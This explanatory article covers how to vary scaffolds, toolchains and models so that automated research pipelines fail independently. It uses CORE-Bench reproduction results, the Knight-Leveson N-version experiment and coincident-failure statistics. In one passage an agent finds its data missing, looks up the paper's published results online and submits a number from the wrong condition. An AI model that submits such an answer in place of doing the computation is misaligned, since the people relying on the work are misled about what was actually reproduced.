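# Varying scaffolds, tools and workflows so that automated research pipelines fail independently

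## What can be varied in an automated research pipeline, and why independence matters

An automated research pipeline is a computer system that takes a research question and returns a result with little or no human work. The question may be as broad as how to train a neural network faster, or as narrow as whether a published number is right. Current pipelines are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Other software runs the model's code and returns the output so the model can try again. The model and this software together make up an AI agent.

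Agents make mistakes, and a wrong number looks much like a right one. One way to check a result is to derive it again with a second pipeline, built differently from the first, and compare the two results. How strongly a match supports the result depends on how often both pipelines would go wrong together, which depends on what they have in common.

### The layers of a pipeline

Reproducing a published result from a paper's own code is about the simplest research task for an agent, and it has a known answer. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) turned 90 papers into such tasks. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the required software, work out which command to run, run it, and find the requested number in the output. In one sample task, this number is a neural network's test accuracy after ten passes through the training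 data (epoch 10). The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Less than two years later, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 20 agent configurations on a corrected set of 39 tasks, and the best solved all 39.

Nadgir and colleagues also picked numbers from 20 published papers for people to reproduce, with and without an agent's help. One of these, used as an example here, is 79.20%, the accuracy of a neural network trained with a method called DropMessage on PubMed, a dataset of linked medical papers. An agent that tries to reproduce this number depends on six layers, and any of them can spoil the result. The failures described below happened on other tasks, most of them in the same study.

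The language model reads the paper and the README, writes the commands and interprets the output. In that last step, it can pick the wrong number. On a task that asked for a score from a drug-sensitivity benchmark, GPT-5.4 computed all four of the benchmark's scores but reported the wrong one. With DropMessage, the equivalent mistake would be reporting the accuracy on a different dataset.

The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the software around the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list what it manages, including the tools the model may use, its context (the text it can take into account at any moment), its standing instructions, calls to other models, votes among several answers, and rounds of self-critique. The scaffold also runs the loop and determines when it stops. Codex CLI, Claude Code, OpenCode and CORE-Agent are scaffolds. A scaffold can fail for reasons unrelated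 to the science. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, reports that OpenAI broke several scaffolds at once by removing a parameter called "stop" for two of its models.

The toolchain is the set of languages, compilers, packages and command-line programs the agent uses. In one of the original CORE-Bench tasks, the agent had to read a value off a curve of a classifier's performance. The paper's own runs used Python 3.6, and an agent that ran the same script under Python 3.12 with newer libraries got a different value.

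A search strategy is the rule an agent uses to decide what to try next. In open-ended research, it determines which idea to test next. In a reproduction task, it mostly determines whether the agent responds to an error by repairing the code, rewriting it or looking elsewhere. The typical failure is to persist with the wrong problem. OpenCode, running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to compile a package that the requested figure did not need, hit two time limits while doing so, and then ran out of time for the whole task. Nadgir and colleagues attributed 14 of the 56 failures they analysed to repeated, unproductive fixes like these.

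The decomposition plan is how the agent splits the question into steps and orders them. For DropMessage, a natural plan would be to fetch the code, build the software environment, download PubMed, train the network and read off the accuracy. Splitting the work can introduce errors. One paper's script sets a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, at the start and draws the samples for a statistical test later. An agent that reruns only the test to save time skips the seed and gets a different p-value on each run.

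The last part that can be varied is the environment, which includes the machine image, the file system, the data, the network services, and the grader (the program that marks the answer). In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist, so the input folder was empty. CORE-Agent with GPT-5.4 did not fix the links. It searched the web for the paper's reported results and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. When the same scaffold ran with Claude Opus 4.6 and had a similar fault, it rebuilt the links and got the right answer.

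That last pair of runs also shows why it is hard to attribute a failure to one layer. The defect was in the environment, but whether it did harm depended on the model. Nadgir and colleagues similarly could not cleanly separate the effects of model and scaffold. An engineer can swap each of the six layers, but a swap in one may change what happens in the others.

### Checking a result by deriving it again

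The easiest check is to run the same pipeline twice. This catches accidents, such as a download that broke off halfway, but not defects in the pipeline itself. The agent with Python 3.12 will get the newer answer both times. A second pipeline with an older Python, or with a different scaffold or plan, might not have the same defect.

Suppose two pipelines each get 10% of tasks wrong. Their failures are independent if knowing that one failed on a task gives no information about whether the other did. Both are then wrong on 1% of tasks (10% of 10%). If they always fail together, both are wrong on 10%, and the second pipeline adds cost but no benefit. The table shows these two cases for 1,000 tasks, along with one in between, where the second pipeline fails on half of the tasks the first gets wrong. The last column assumes the worst case, in which two wrong pipelines always report the same wrong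 value.

| How the failures relate | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Share of matching results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Half of them shared | 850 | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| Always together | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% |

The third column deserves a second look. Disagreements drop from 180 to none as the check gets worse. So two pipelines that hardly ever disagree may both be reliable, or they may be wrong together, and the rate of agreement alone does not settle which. (Failures can also avoid each other, and then both pipelines are wrong on less than 1% of tasks.)

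A coincident failure occurs when two or more pipelines fail on the same task. Coincident failures need not have a common cause, since even the independent pair has ten of them. A common-mode fault, such as the missing "stop" parameter, is a single defect in something the pipelines share or do alike that makes several of them fail together. A shared defect does not always make the pipelines fail. In the task with the broken data links, Nadgir and colleagues found a second defect: the path to the working folder was longer than the 108 bytes the operating system allows for a certain kind of connection, which crashed the paper's code. Codex CLI and OpenCode, both running GPT-5.4, hit this crash separately, found the cause, applied the same small patch and finished with the right answer.

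### N-version programming and the Knight-Leveson experiment

Checking one program against another is a much older idea than AI agents. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), the computer scientists Chen and Avizienis proposed it under the name N-version programming. They adapted it from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a component and take a vote among their outputs. In the software version, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N programs then run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. Avizienis worked out that if each program fails rarely and the failures are independent, the probability that a majority is wrong should fall exponentially as N grows.

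Multi-version programming was in use by the mid-1980s. According to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on enormous numbers of inputs and counting every agreement as a correct answer, since working out the correct answers by hand is slow and expensive. Cross-checking two research pipelines relies on the same inference from agreement to correctness.

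Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Redundancy had failed in this way even in hardware, and they mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Nobody had tested the independence of separately written programs in a way that allowed a firm statistical conclusion, so they set out to do so.

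In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all used Pascal, with one prescribed compiler at each university. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 values in each output with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

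Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual count was 1,255. That excess is about a hundred standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the chosen significance level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written in different places also failed together. Version 3, from Virginia, and version 20, from Irvine, did so 325 times, compared with about two predicted from their separate failure rates.

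Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same faults. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another explanation is that compilers and testing remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

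The experiment used one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this program and that N-version systems may therefore be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Their work was still disputed, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complain that some proponents of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about it. Ron and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also had to reject independence.

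The 1986 experiment's findings carry over to research pipelines only in part. The experiment varied the programmer and kept the programming language fixed, along with the compiler within each university. A team that builds two pipelines around one language model does the reverse, keeping the "programmer" and changing everything around it. The experiment gives good reason to measure independence before relying on it, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much independence a team gains by changing only what surrounds the model.

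### Three meanings of "the same failure"

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a program's output differed from the reference, regardless of what the wrong output was. Their figure of 1,255 is therefore the number of inputs on which more than one program failed. "The same failure" can also mean giving the same wrong answer, or showing the same kind of failure on different tasks.

The drug-sensitivity task shows how the first two can differ. GPT-5.4 passed it under OpenCode but failed it under CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, so a pass/fail record would show the last two failing together. With reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers) set to high, Codex CLI reported the same wrong quantity as CORE-Agent, and anyone who compared the two results would have found a match and trusted it. With reasoning effort set to medium, Codex CLI skipped a preprocessing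 step, so it reported a wrong value. Comparing that value with CORE-Agent's would probably have revealed a problem, although both pipelines had failed.

How well comparing two pipelines exposes errors depends on the question. If the answer is yes or no, as in a decision to launch, two pipelines that are both wrong always agree. If the answer is a four-digit number, there are so many possible wrong values that two pipelines that err for unrelated reasons will rarely give the same one. Most unrelated errors then show up as mismatches, and the main remaining danger is errors with a common cause, which can lead both pipelines to the same wrong value.

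Programs can share a mistake and still fail on different inputs, as some of the 1986 programs did. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with a computer's limited precision, comparing cosines gives wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another mistake caused much more overlap. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

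A shared weakness therefore doesn't reliably show how often two pipelines fail together. Neither does a tally of AI failures by cause, such as Nadgir and colleagues' sorting of 56 failures into eight root causes. Two scaffolds with identical tallies might fail on exactly the same tasks or on entirely different ones, and only a task-by-task record of results can show which.

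## How coincident failure is modelled and measured

A task-by-task record shows how often two pipelines failed together. To judge whether that rate is high, we need an expected rate to compare it with. If the failures are independent, the expected rate is the product of the two pipelines' failure rates. In the 1980s, researchers on N-version programming derived two more general formulas, in which the expected rate depends on which tasks are hard for which pipelines.

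### Two pipelines of the same kind

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification. They called the proportion of these programs that would fail on an input x the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function, θ(x). For research pipelines, x is a task, and θ(x) is the probability that a pipeline drawn at random from a given kind fails on it. The average of θ(x) over all tasks, weighted by how common each task is, is the overall failure rate, p.

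The derivation is short. Fix one task and draw two pipelines of the same kind separately. Each fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over tasks gives the mean of θ². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so the mean of θ² must equal p² plus the variance:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

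If two pipelines of one kind failed independently, the probability that both fail on a task would be p², where p is the average probability that one fails. The model adds the variance in difficulty between tasks, which cannot be negative. On average, the two pipelines therefore fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and equally often only if every task is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second.

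Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together, because one failure is evidence that the task is hard, which makes another failure more likely. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the probability that one program fails when the other has failed as p + Var(θ)/p, where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input and p is the average of θ over all use. In the paper's example, one of five possible inputs makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare and cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A program fails only 0.58% of the time, but when it does, a second program has a 64% chance of failing on the same input. The pair therefore fails together about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

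As that example suggests, programs can fail rarely and still not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a case in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be wrong on fewer than one input in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

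The formula gives the average over many randomly drawn pairs, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs may fail on entirely different inputs even when drawn from a population with constant difficulty, just as two heads in a row do not show that a coin is biased. A team that has built two pipelines therefore still has to measure how often those two fail together.

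In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs are deterministic, so a program that fails on an input always fails on it, and chance enters only through which program gets written. This assumption fits AI pipelines badly, because a pipeline can fail on a task in one run and solve it in the next. In this respect, pipelines are more like the hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996), which discusses an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps. Either pump may or may not start under given conditions, and harsh conditions make failure more likely for both. Littlewood arrives at the same formula for this case. "Two pipelines of one kind" can therefore mean two runs of one unchanged pipeline, with θ(x) as the chance that a run fails on task x.

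### Two pipelines of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Each kind now has its own difficulty function. On a given task, a pipeline of kind A and one of kind B both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over tasks gives:

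P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. When it is negative, forced variation can make A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose tasks come in four equally common types. A pipeline of kind A fails on 40% of type 1 tasks and never on the others, so it fails on 10% of tasks overall. The table pairs it with four possible partners, each of which also fails on 10% of tasks overall and never on types 3 and 4.

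| Partner of the first A pipeline | Partner's failures on type 1 | Partner's failures on type 2 | Both fail, overall | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of A | 40% | 0% | 4% | +0.03 |
| B, with a different hard type | 0% | 40% | 0% | −0.01 |
| B, with its failures split evenly | 20% | 20% | 2% | +0.01 |
| B, with the same hard type as A | 40% | 0% | 4% | +0.03 |

If the two pipelines failed independently, both would fail on 1% of tasks. Two runs of A both fail on 16% of type 1 tasks, which is 4% of all tasks. If B fails only on type 2 tasks, it never fails together with A. If B instead fails only on type 1 tasks, both fail on 4% of all tasks, so replacing the second run of A with B gains nothing, even if B has a different scaffold, language and plan. If B's failures are split evenly between the two types, both pipelines fail on 2% of tasks, which is twice the rate for independent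 pipelines and half the rate for two runs of A.

The joint failure rate for a mixed pair, one run of A and one of B, is never higher than the average of the rates for two runs of A and for two runs of B. That average minus the mixed pair's rate equals half the mean of (θA − θB)², which can't be negative and is larger the more the difficulty functions of A and B differ.

A mixed pair may still be worse than two runs of the better kind. Suppose B fails on 80% of type 2 tasks and 50% of type 1 tasks. Its weak spot is different from A's, but A and B both fail on 5% of tasks, while two runs of A both fail on 4%. Littlewood and colleagues warn of this trade-off between variety and quality. They add that two mediocre but very different methods can sometimes beat a pair that includes the best one. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, an even spread of methods is best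 for a system that needs only one success. With three kinds of pipeline and five runs, that means a 2–2–1 split rather than 3–1–1.

There is little evidence of a negative covariance in real programs. Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application, partly because estimating a difficulty function takes many programs of each kind. The negative result used 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, more than any real project would commission. Difficulty functions are much easier to estimate for AI pipelines, since a team can run the same pipeline on the same task many times and count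 the failures.

### Faults in a shared component

Both formulas assume that, on any given task, one pipeline's failure does not make another's more likely. A shared component can break this assumption. If two pipelines call the same data service and it goes down, both fail, even on an easy task.

Suppose each pipeline fails on 10% of tasks, and a shared component makes them all fail on the same 3%. Each pipeline must then fail for its own reasons on about 7.2% of the remaining tasks, because 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072 is about 0.10. If those separate failures are independent, two pipelines both fail on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² of tasks, or about 3.5%. A third pipeline lowers the rate at which all fail to 3.04% and a fourth lowers it to 3.003%, but adding more pipelines with the same component cannot bring it below 3%.

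Coincident failures caused by task difficulty become rarer as runs are added. In the earlier example, two runs of A both fail on 4% of tasks, three all fail on 1.6%, and ten all fail on only 0.003%. Even when each run has a 40% chance of failing a task, one will eventually succeed. But a broken shared component leaves no run any chance of success, so more runs don't help. If the defect always affects the same tasks, the difficulty functions can also represent it as a set of tasks with θ = 1 for every kind of pipeline.

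Reliability engineers summarise common causes with a beta-factor. Littlewood defines it as the probability that, if one channel of a redundant system has failed, the others have also failed from a common cause. In the example, it is 3 points out of 10, or 0.3. Littlewood cites a 1981 study of hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues that claimed data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The same study considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. To meet that target, each component could fail on up to 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on no more than 0.5% with realistic common causes.

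The beta-factor is convenient because it treats the common share of failures as a constant, but Littlewood doubts that this is safe. General quality work might reduce common and separate faults in the same proportion, or common faults might be different in kind and survive it. Suppose a team halves each pipeline's failure rate from 10% to 5%. If the beta-factor stays at 0.3, the rate at which both pipelines fail drops from 3.5% to about 1.6%. If all the improvement comes from separate faults, the 3 percentage points of common failures remain, the beta-factor rises to 0.6, and both pipelines still fail on about 3% of tasks. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. For a research pipeline, replacing the shared component and rerunning the tasks would be a more direct test than borrowing a value from hardware.

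### Measuring overlap in a record of failures

Knight and Leveson's z-statistic uses the record of a whole set of programs at once. From each program's own failure rate, they computed the probability that no program fails on a given test and the probability that exactly one does. What is left over is P, the probability that two or more fail together if failures are independent. With n tests and K observed coincident failures:

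z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The numerator of z is the number of coincident failures minus the number expected under independence, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number under independence. A large z is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. If the failure rates and the pattern of overlap stay the same, running four times as many tests doubles z. The expected number of coincident failures also affects z. In the repetition of the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the Python programs and the Pascal programs each produced 419 coincident failures, but z was 81 for Python and 253 for Pascal. The difference arose because the expected number was 24 for Python and fewer than 3 for Pascal.

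A high z also does not identify a cause. The calculation assumes that a given program is equally likely to fail on every test. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that programs can fail together more often than predicted just because some tests are harder than others, even if the programs share no component and the programmers have no contact.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, adapted the z-statistic to pairs of programs. If one program fails Fi of T tests and the other fails Fj, and the failures fall at random, the programs should share Fi × Fj / T failures on average. For example, if one program fails 20 of 100 tests and the other fails 10, they should share 2 failures. If they share 8, the excess of 6 is about five standard deviations. This calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so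 a few hard edge cases could dominate the result. To limit this distortion, Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately from ordinary tests.

The phi correlation, φ, describes the strength of the overlap instead. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of passes and failures:

φ = (P(both fail) − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

For the pair that shares 8 failures, φ is 0.5. With 10,000 tests and the same proportions, φ would still be 0.5, but the excess of shared failures would grow from five standard deviations to fifty. Nogueira and colleagues' pairwise z is φ times the square root of T − 1. In the example with four task types, φ is 0.33 for two runs of A and −0.11 for A paired with the B whose hard task type is different.

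When two pipelines each fail on 10% of tasks and never fail together, φ is −0.11, which may look like a weak effect but is the lowest value possible at those failure rates. When failure rates differ, φ also cannot reach 1. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the straight-line mistake caused 37 failures in one program and 231 in another. The second program failed in all 37 of the cases where the first did, yet φ for these failures is only about 0.40. It is safer to report φ alongside the two failure rates and the number of shared failures.

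φ is undefined for any pair in which one pipeline never fails, because the denominator is zero. This happens often with good programs. Ron and colleagues compared 761 pairs of programs in different languages and could compute φ for only 146, because in each of the other 615 pairs the tests found no faults in at least one program. Any summary of the 146 values omits those pairs, so it makes the whole set look worse than it is.

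### Run-to-run randomness and the rerun baseline

None of these statistics by itself separates the effect of changing the scaffold or plan from the effect of running the pipeline again. A language model samples its words partly at random, so an agent may try a different fix or read a different file the second time. Suppose two runs of pipeline A, with nothing changed, each fail on 10% of tasks. Both fail on 4%, and exactly one fails on 12%. The second run therefore succeeds on 60% of the tasks that the first run failed. If a team switches to another scaffold for the second run and gets the same figures, it has no evidence that the switch helped more than a rerun would have.

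A rerun baseline is the rate at which repeated runs of an unchanged pipeline fail together. The benefit of a change is the drop below this baseline, not the drop below the failure rate of a single run. In the example, a single run fails 10% of the time and the rerun baseline is 4%. If a new scaffold lowers the joint failure rate to 2%, 2 points of the 8-point drop come from the scaffold and 6 come from running the task twice. A fair baseline averages the rerun rates of the old and new pipelines, since the new one may be more or less erratic.

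The baseline, which is how often reruns of the same pipeline fail together, has to be measured because it can vary widely between pipelines with equal failure rates. If a fully deterministic pipeline fails on 10% of tasks, its reruns fail together on all of those tasks. If a pipeline instead fails purely by chance, with a 10% probability on every task, two runs fail together on about 1% of tasks. Changing the scaffold for the second run could greatly reduce shared failures for the deterministic pipeline, but for the random one it would be no better than a rerun unless the new scaffold is more reliable. Ron and colleagues ran each configuration once, which they list as a limitation. Their results show how failures differ between programs from different configurations, but not how much they would differ between two programs from the same configuration.

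Randomness also inflates another common measure, the success rate of an oracle router, an imaginary selector that picks, for each task, a pipeline that succeeded, if there is one. This rate is one minus the rate at which all the pipelines fail. Its gain over a single pipeline can overstate how well two pipelines complement each other. For A with the B that has a different hard type, the rate is 100%, compared with 90% for each alone. But two runs of A reach 96%, a gain of 6 points, even though the two pipelines are identical.

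The bias grows with the number of pipelines, because the oracle's score counts every lucky success. If ten pipelines each have an independent 50% chance of solving any task, at least one succeeds on 99.9% of tasks. No real selector could get close to that, because nothing about a task indicates which pipeline will be lucky. One remedy is to choose a pipeline for each task using one set of runs and score the choice on a new set. With the ten pipelines, the score falls to 50%, which is correct, since they have no complementary strengths. Another remedy is to compare the oracle's score with that of an oracle choosing among the same number of reruns of a single pipeline. Either way, the oracle remains an upper bound, because a real selector, such as the majority vote that Nogueira and colleagues simulate, must choose without being told which answer is right.

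### Crossing models with scaffolds

An experiment can separate the effects of model, scaffold and chance by running every model in every scaffold and repeating each combination several times. Three models, three scaffolds, 200 tasks and five repeats require 9,000 runs. For each task, there are ten pairs of runs within each cell (a combination of model and scaffold) and 25 pairs between any two cells.

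Pairs of runs within a cell share both model and scaffold, so they give the rerun baseline. Pairs that differ only in scaffold show how far changing the scaffold separates failures, and pairs that differ only in model show the same for the model. Pairs that differ in both show whether the two effects add up. Suppose the joint failure rate is 4% within cells, 3% with a different scaffold, 2% with a different model and 2% with both. Changing the scaffold would then help a team that has to keep its model, but would add nothing for a team already changing its model.

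Separating the effect of the scaffold from that of the model requires crossing them, which means running each model in each scaffold. If a team runs one model in one scaffold and another model in another, any drop in shared failures could come from either change. Ron and colleagues ran Claude Code only with Anthropic's models, Codex only with OpenAI's and Gemini's agent only with Google's, so changing the agent always meant changing the model. They did cross every pairing of agent and model with three programming languages. Nogueira and colleagues crossed twelve models with five languages and three ways of writing the prompt, and compared groups of programs from one model with mixed groups. However, their models wrote programs directly from a prompt, so there was no scaffold to vary.

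If a pipeline fails in two of five runs on a task, the estimated chance that two runs both fail is 10%, because one of the ten pairs of different runs consists of two failures. Squaring the 40% failure rate gives 16%, which is too high on average because it in effect also pairs each run with itself. The order of the runs matters too. If all runs with one scaffold take place on the same afternoon and a network service fails, the outage will look like a weakness of that scaffold. Mixing runs of different configurations over time avoids this.

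Repeating runs on a task improves the estimate of how hard that task is, but gives no information about tasks outside the benchmark. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, rather than single runs. These error bars are wide for small benchmarks. With 39 tasks, the size of the corrected CORE-Bench set, two pipelines that each fail on 10% of tasks would fail together on 0.4 tasks on average if they were independent, and on 1.6 if they overlapped as much as two runs of A. These two cases are hard to distinguish with only one run of each pipeline.

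## Changing the scaffold around the same model

Changing the scaffold is an easy way to build a second pipeline with the same model. Several studies from 2026 ran the same models in more than one scaffold and found that the scaffold affects how an agent works and what kinds of problems it has. Their results differ on how much the scaffold changes which tasks the agent fails, and few of the studies include the reruns needed to resolve this.

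### How a scaffold alters a run

The tools in a scaffold affect which kinds of evidence a model uses. Some questions in CORE-Bench v1.1, the corrected set of 39 reproduction tasks, are about a figure, but an agent can answer them from the text that the paper's code prints. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code got 3% of its answers by looking at a figure, compared with 62% in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, the share was 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent.

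Agents that read a figure by eye were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when they had abandoned the original code and used a figure as a fallback. An agent can also check its reading of a figure by recomputing the result in code. In one CORE-Agent run, Opus 4.6 sent a plot to a vision model, which returned the wrong group. Opus 4.6 then recomputed the result, found the conflict and gave the right answer.

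A scaffold also controls what the model sees of its own work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong folder and got its first error message 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work with Git. A scaffold that displayed the current folder after each command would have exposed the mistake immediately.

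In long runs, the text may become too long for the model to take in at once, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material. This can remove a requirement given at the start of the task. Zhao and colleagues attributed 14.9% of the failures they studied to the agent ignoring or forgetting a requirement. Their categories do not separate requirements the model overlooked from those the scaffold had removed.

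When a script crashes, an agent can repair the fault or write its own version of the analysis. Codex CLI chose repairs 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. Across all scaffolds, Nadgir and colleagues found that repairs led to the right answer in 95% of 269 cases and rewrites in 68% of 59. The gap was the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it doesn't arise from agents rewriting more often on hard tasks. This comparison doesn't control for how badly a run had already gone when the agent decided to rewrite.

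Scaffolds also differ in when they end a run. One task asked which group of patients had the highest median value of a measure of heart shape. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 produced output in a format that ended the run after eight messages, before the analysis had started. Its answer came from an unrelated notebook. The same model solved the task in 56 messages in Codex CLI and 35 in OpenCode.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. On one task, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code computed the correct value but ran out of time before the scaffold collected it. The same model worked faster in OpenCode and finished.

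Even two versions of one scaffold can behave very differently. With GPT-5.1, version 0.122 of Codex CLI was about 40% more accurate than version 0.130.0. The later version ran about two thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much output. A team that records only "GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI" would not know which version it had used.

### Three models in four scaffolds

Nadgir and colleagues ran Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, in OpenCode and in the scaffold made by each model's developer. The table shows how many of the 39 tasks each combination failed.

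| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 4 (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 6 | 2 at medium reasoning effort, 1 at high (Codex CLI) |

CORE-Agent is the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. A scaffold's benefit therefore depends on the model, and a team cannot rely on results from a different model to choose a good second scaffold.

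A language model sorted the 56 failures by cause, using the logs of the runs:

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer in the wrong format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong quantity or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Fell back on a figure or the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
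| Rounding or precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

All of OpenCode's failures came from trouble finishing the work. They were spread almost evenly across the three models, so the scaffold or its 45-minute limit probably explains the pattern. CORE-Agent's failures are harder to interpret because 19 of the 26 came from GPT-5.4. The many wrong quantities may be specific to CORE-Agent's pairing with that model.

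For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task had at least one scaffold that solved it, so an oracle router would score 100%. That is four tasks more than Opus 4.5's best single score and only one more than GPT-5.4's. If Opus 4.5's failures in the three scaffolds were independent, all three would fail together on 0.13 tasks on average, so a perfect score would be likely. A perfect score is also compatible with some positive correlation between failures. The result shows that each model could solve every task, but three runs in a single scaffold might have shown the same.

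### Two scaffolds with the same score

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven of the 39 tasks in each. But according to Nadgir and colleagues, the two scaffolds had different outcomes on 12 tasks. Those tasks account for 12 of the 14 failures, so the other two must come from a single task that failed in both scaffolds. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

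| | OpenCode passes | OpenCode fails |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent passes | 26 (26.3) | 6 (5.7) |
| CORE-Agent fails | 6 (5.7) | 1 (1.3) |

The phi correlation is about −0.04, so on these figures the failures look independent. If this held up, changing only the scaffold would have removed the kind of overlap that Knight and Leveson found even between programs written by different people.

However, the number 12 is somewhat uncertain, because a chart caption in the paper gives the same number for Opus 4.5's "scaffold-sensitive" tasks, which may refer to all three of its scaffolds, including Claude Code. In that case, the overlap must be larger. The three scaffolds had 18 failures in total and never all failed the same task, so six of the 12 tasks must each account for two failures. Claude Code failed only four tasks, so it was involved in at most four of these six. CORE-Agent and OpenCode must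 then have shared at least two failures, and φ would be at least 0.13.

The sample is too small for the difference between one and two shared failures to matter much. If each scaffold's seven failures fell at random among 39 tasks, the two scaffolds would share two or more failures 37% of the time. Either count is compatible with independence or with a moderate positive correlation.

The two setups also differed in more than the scaffold. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent, and CORE-Agent had the longer time limit. A team could get some of this variation by changing the settings of one scaffold.

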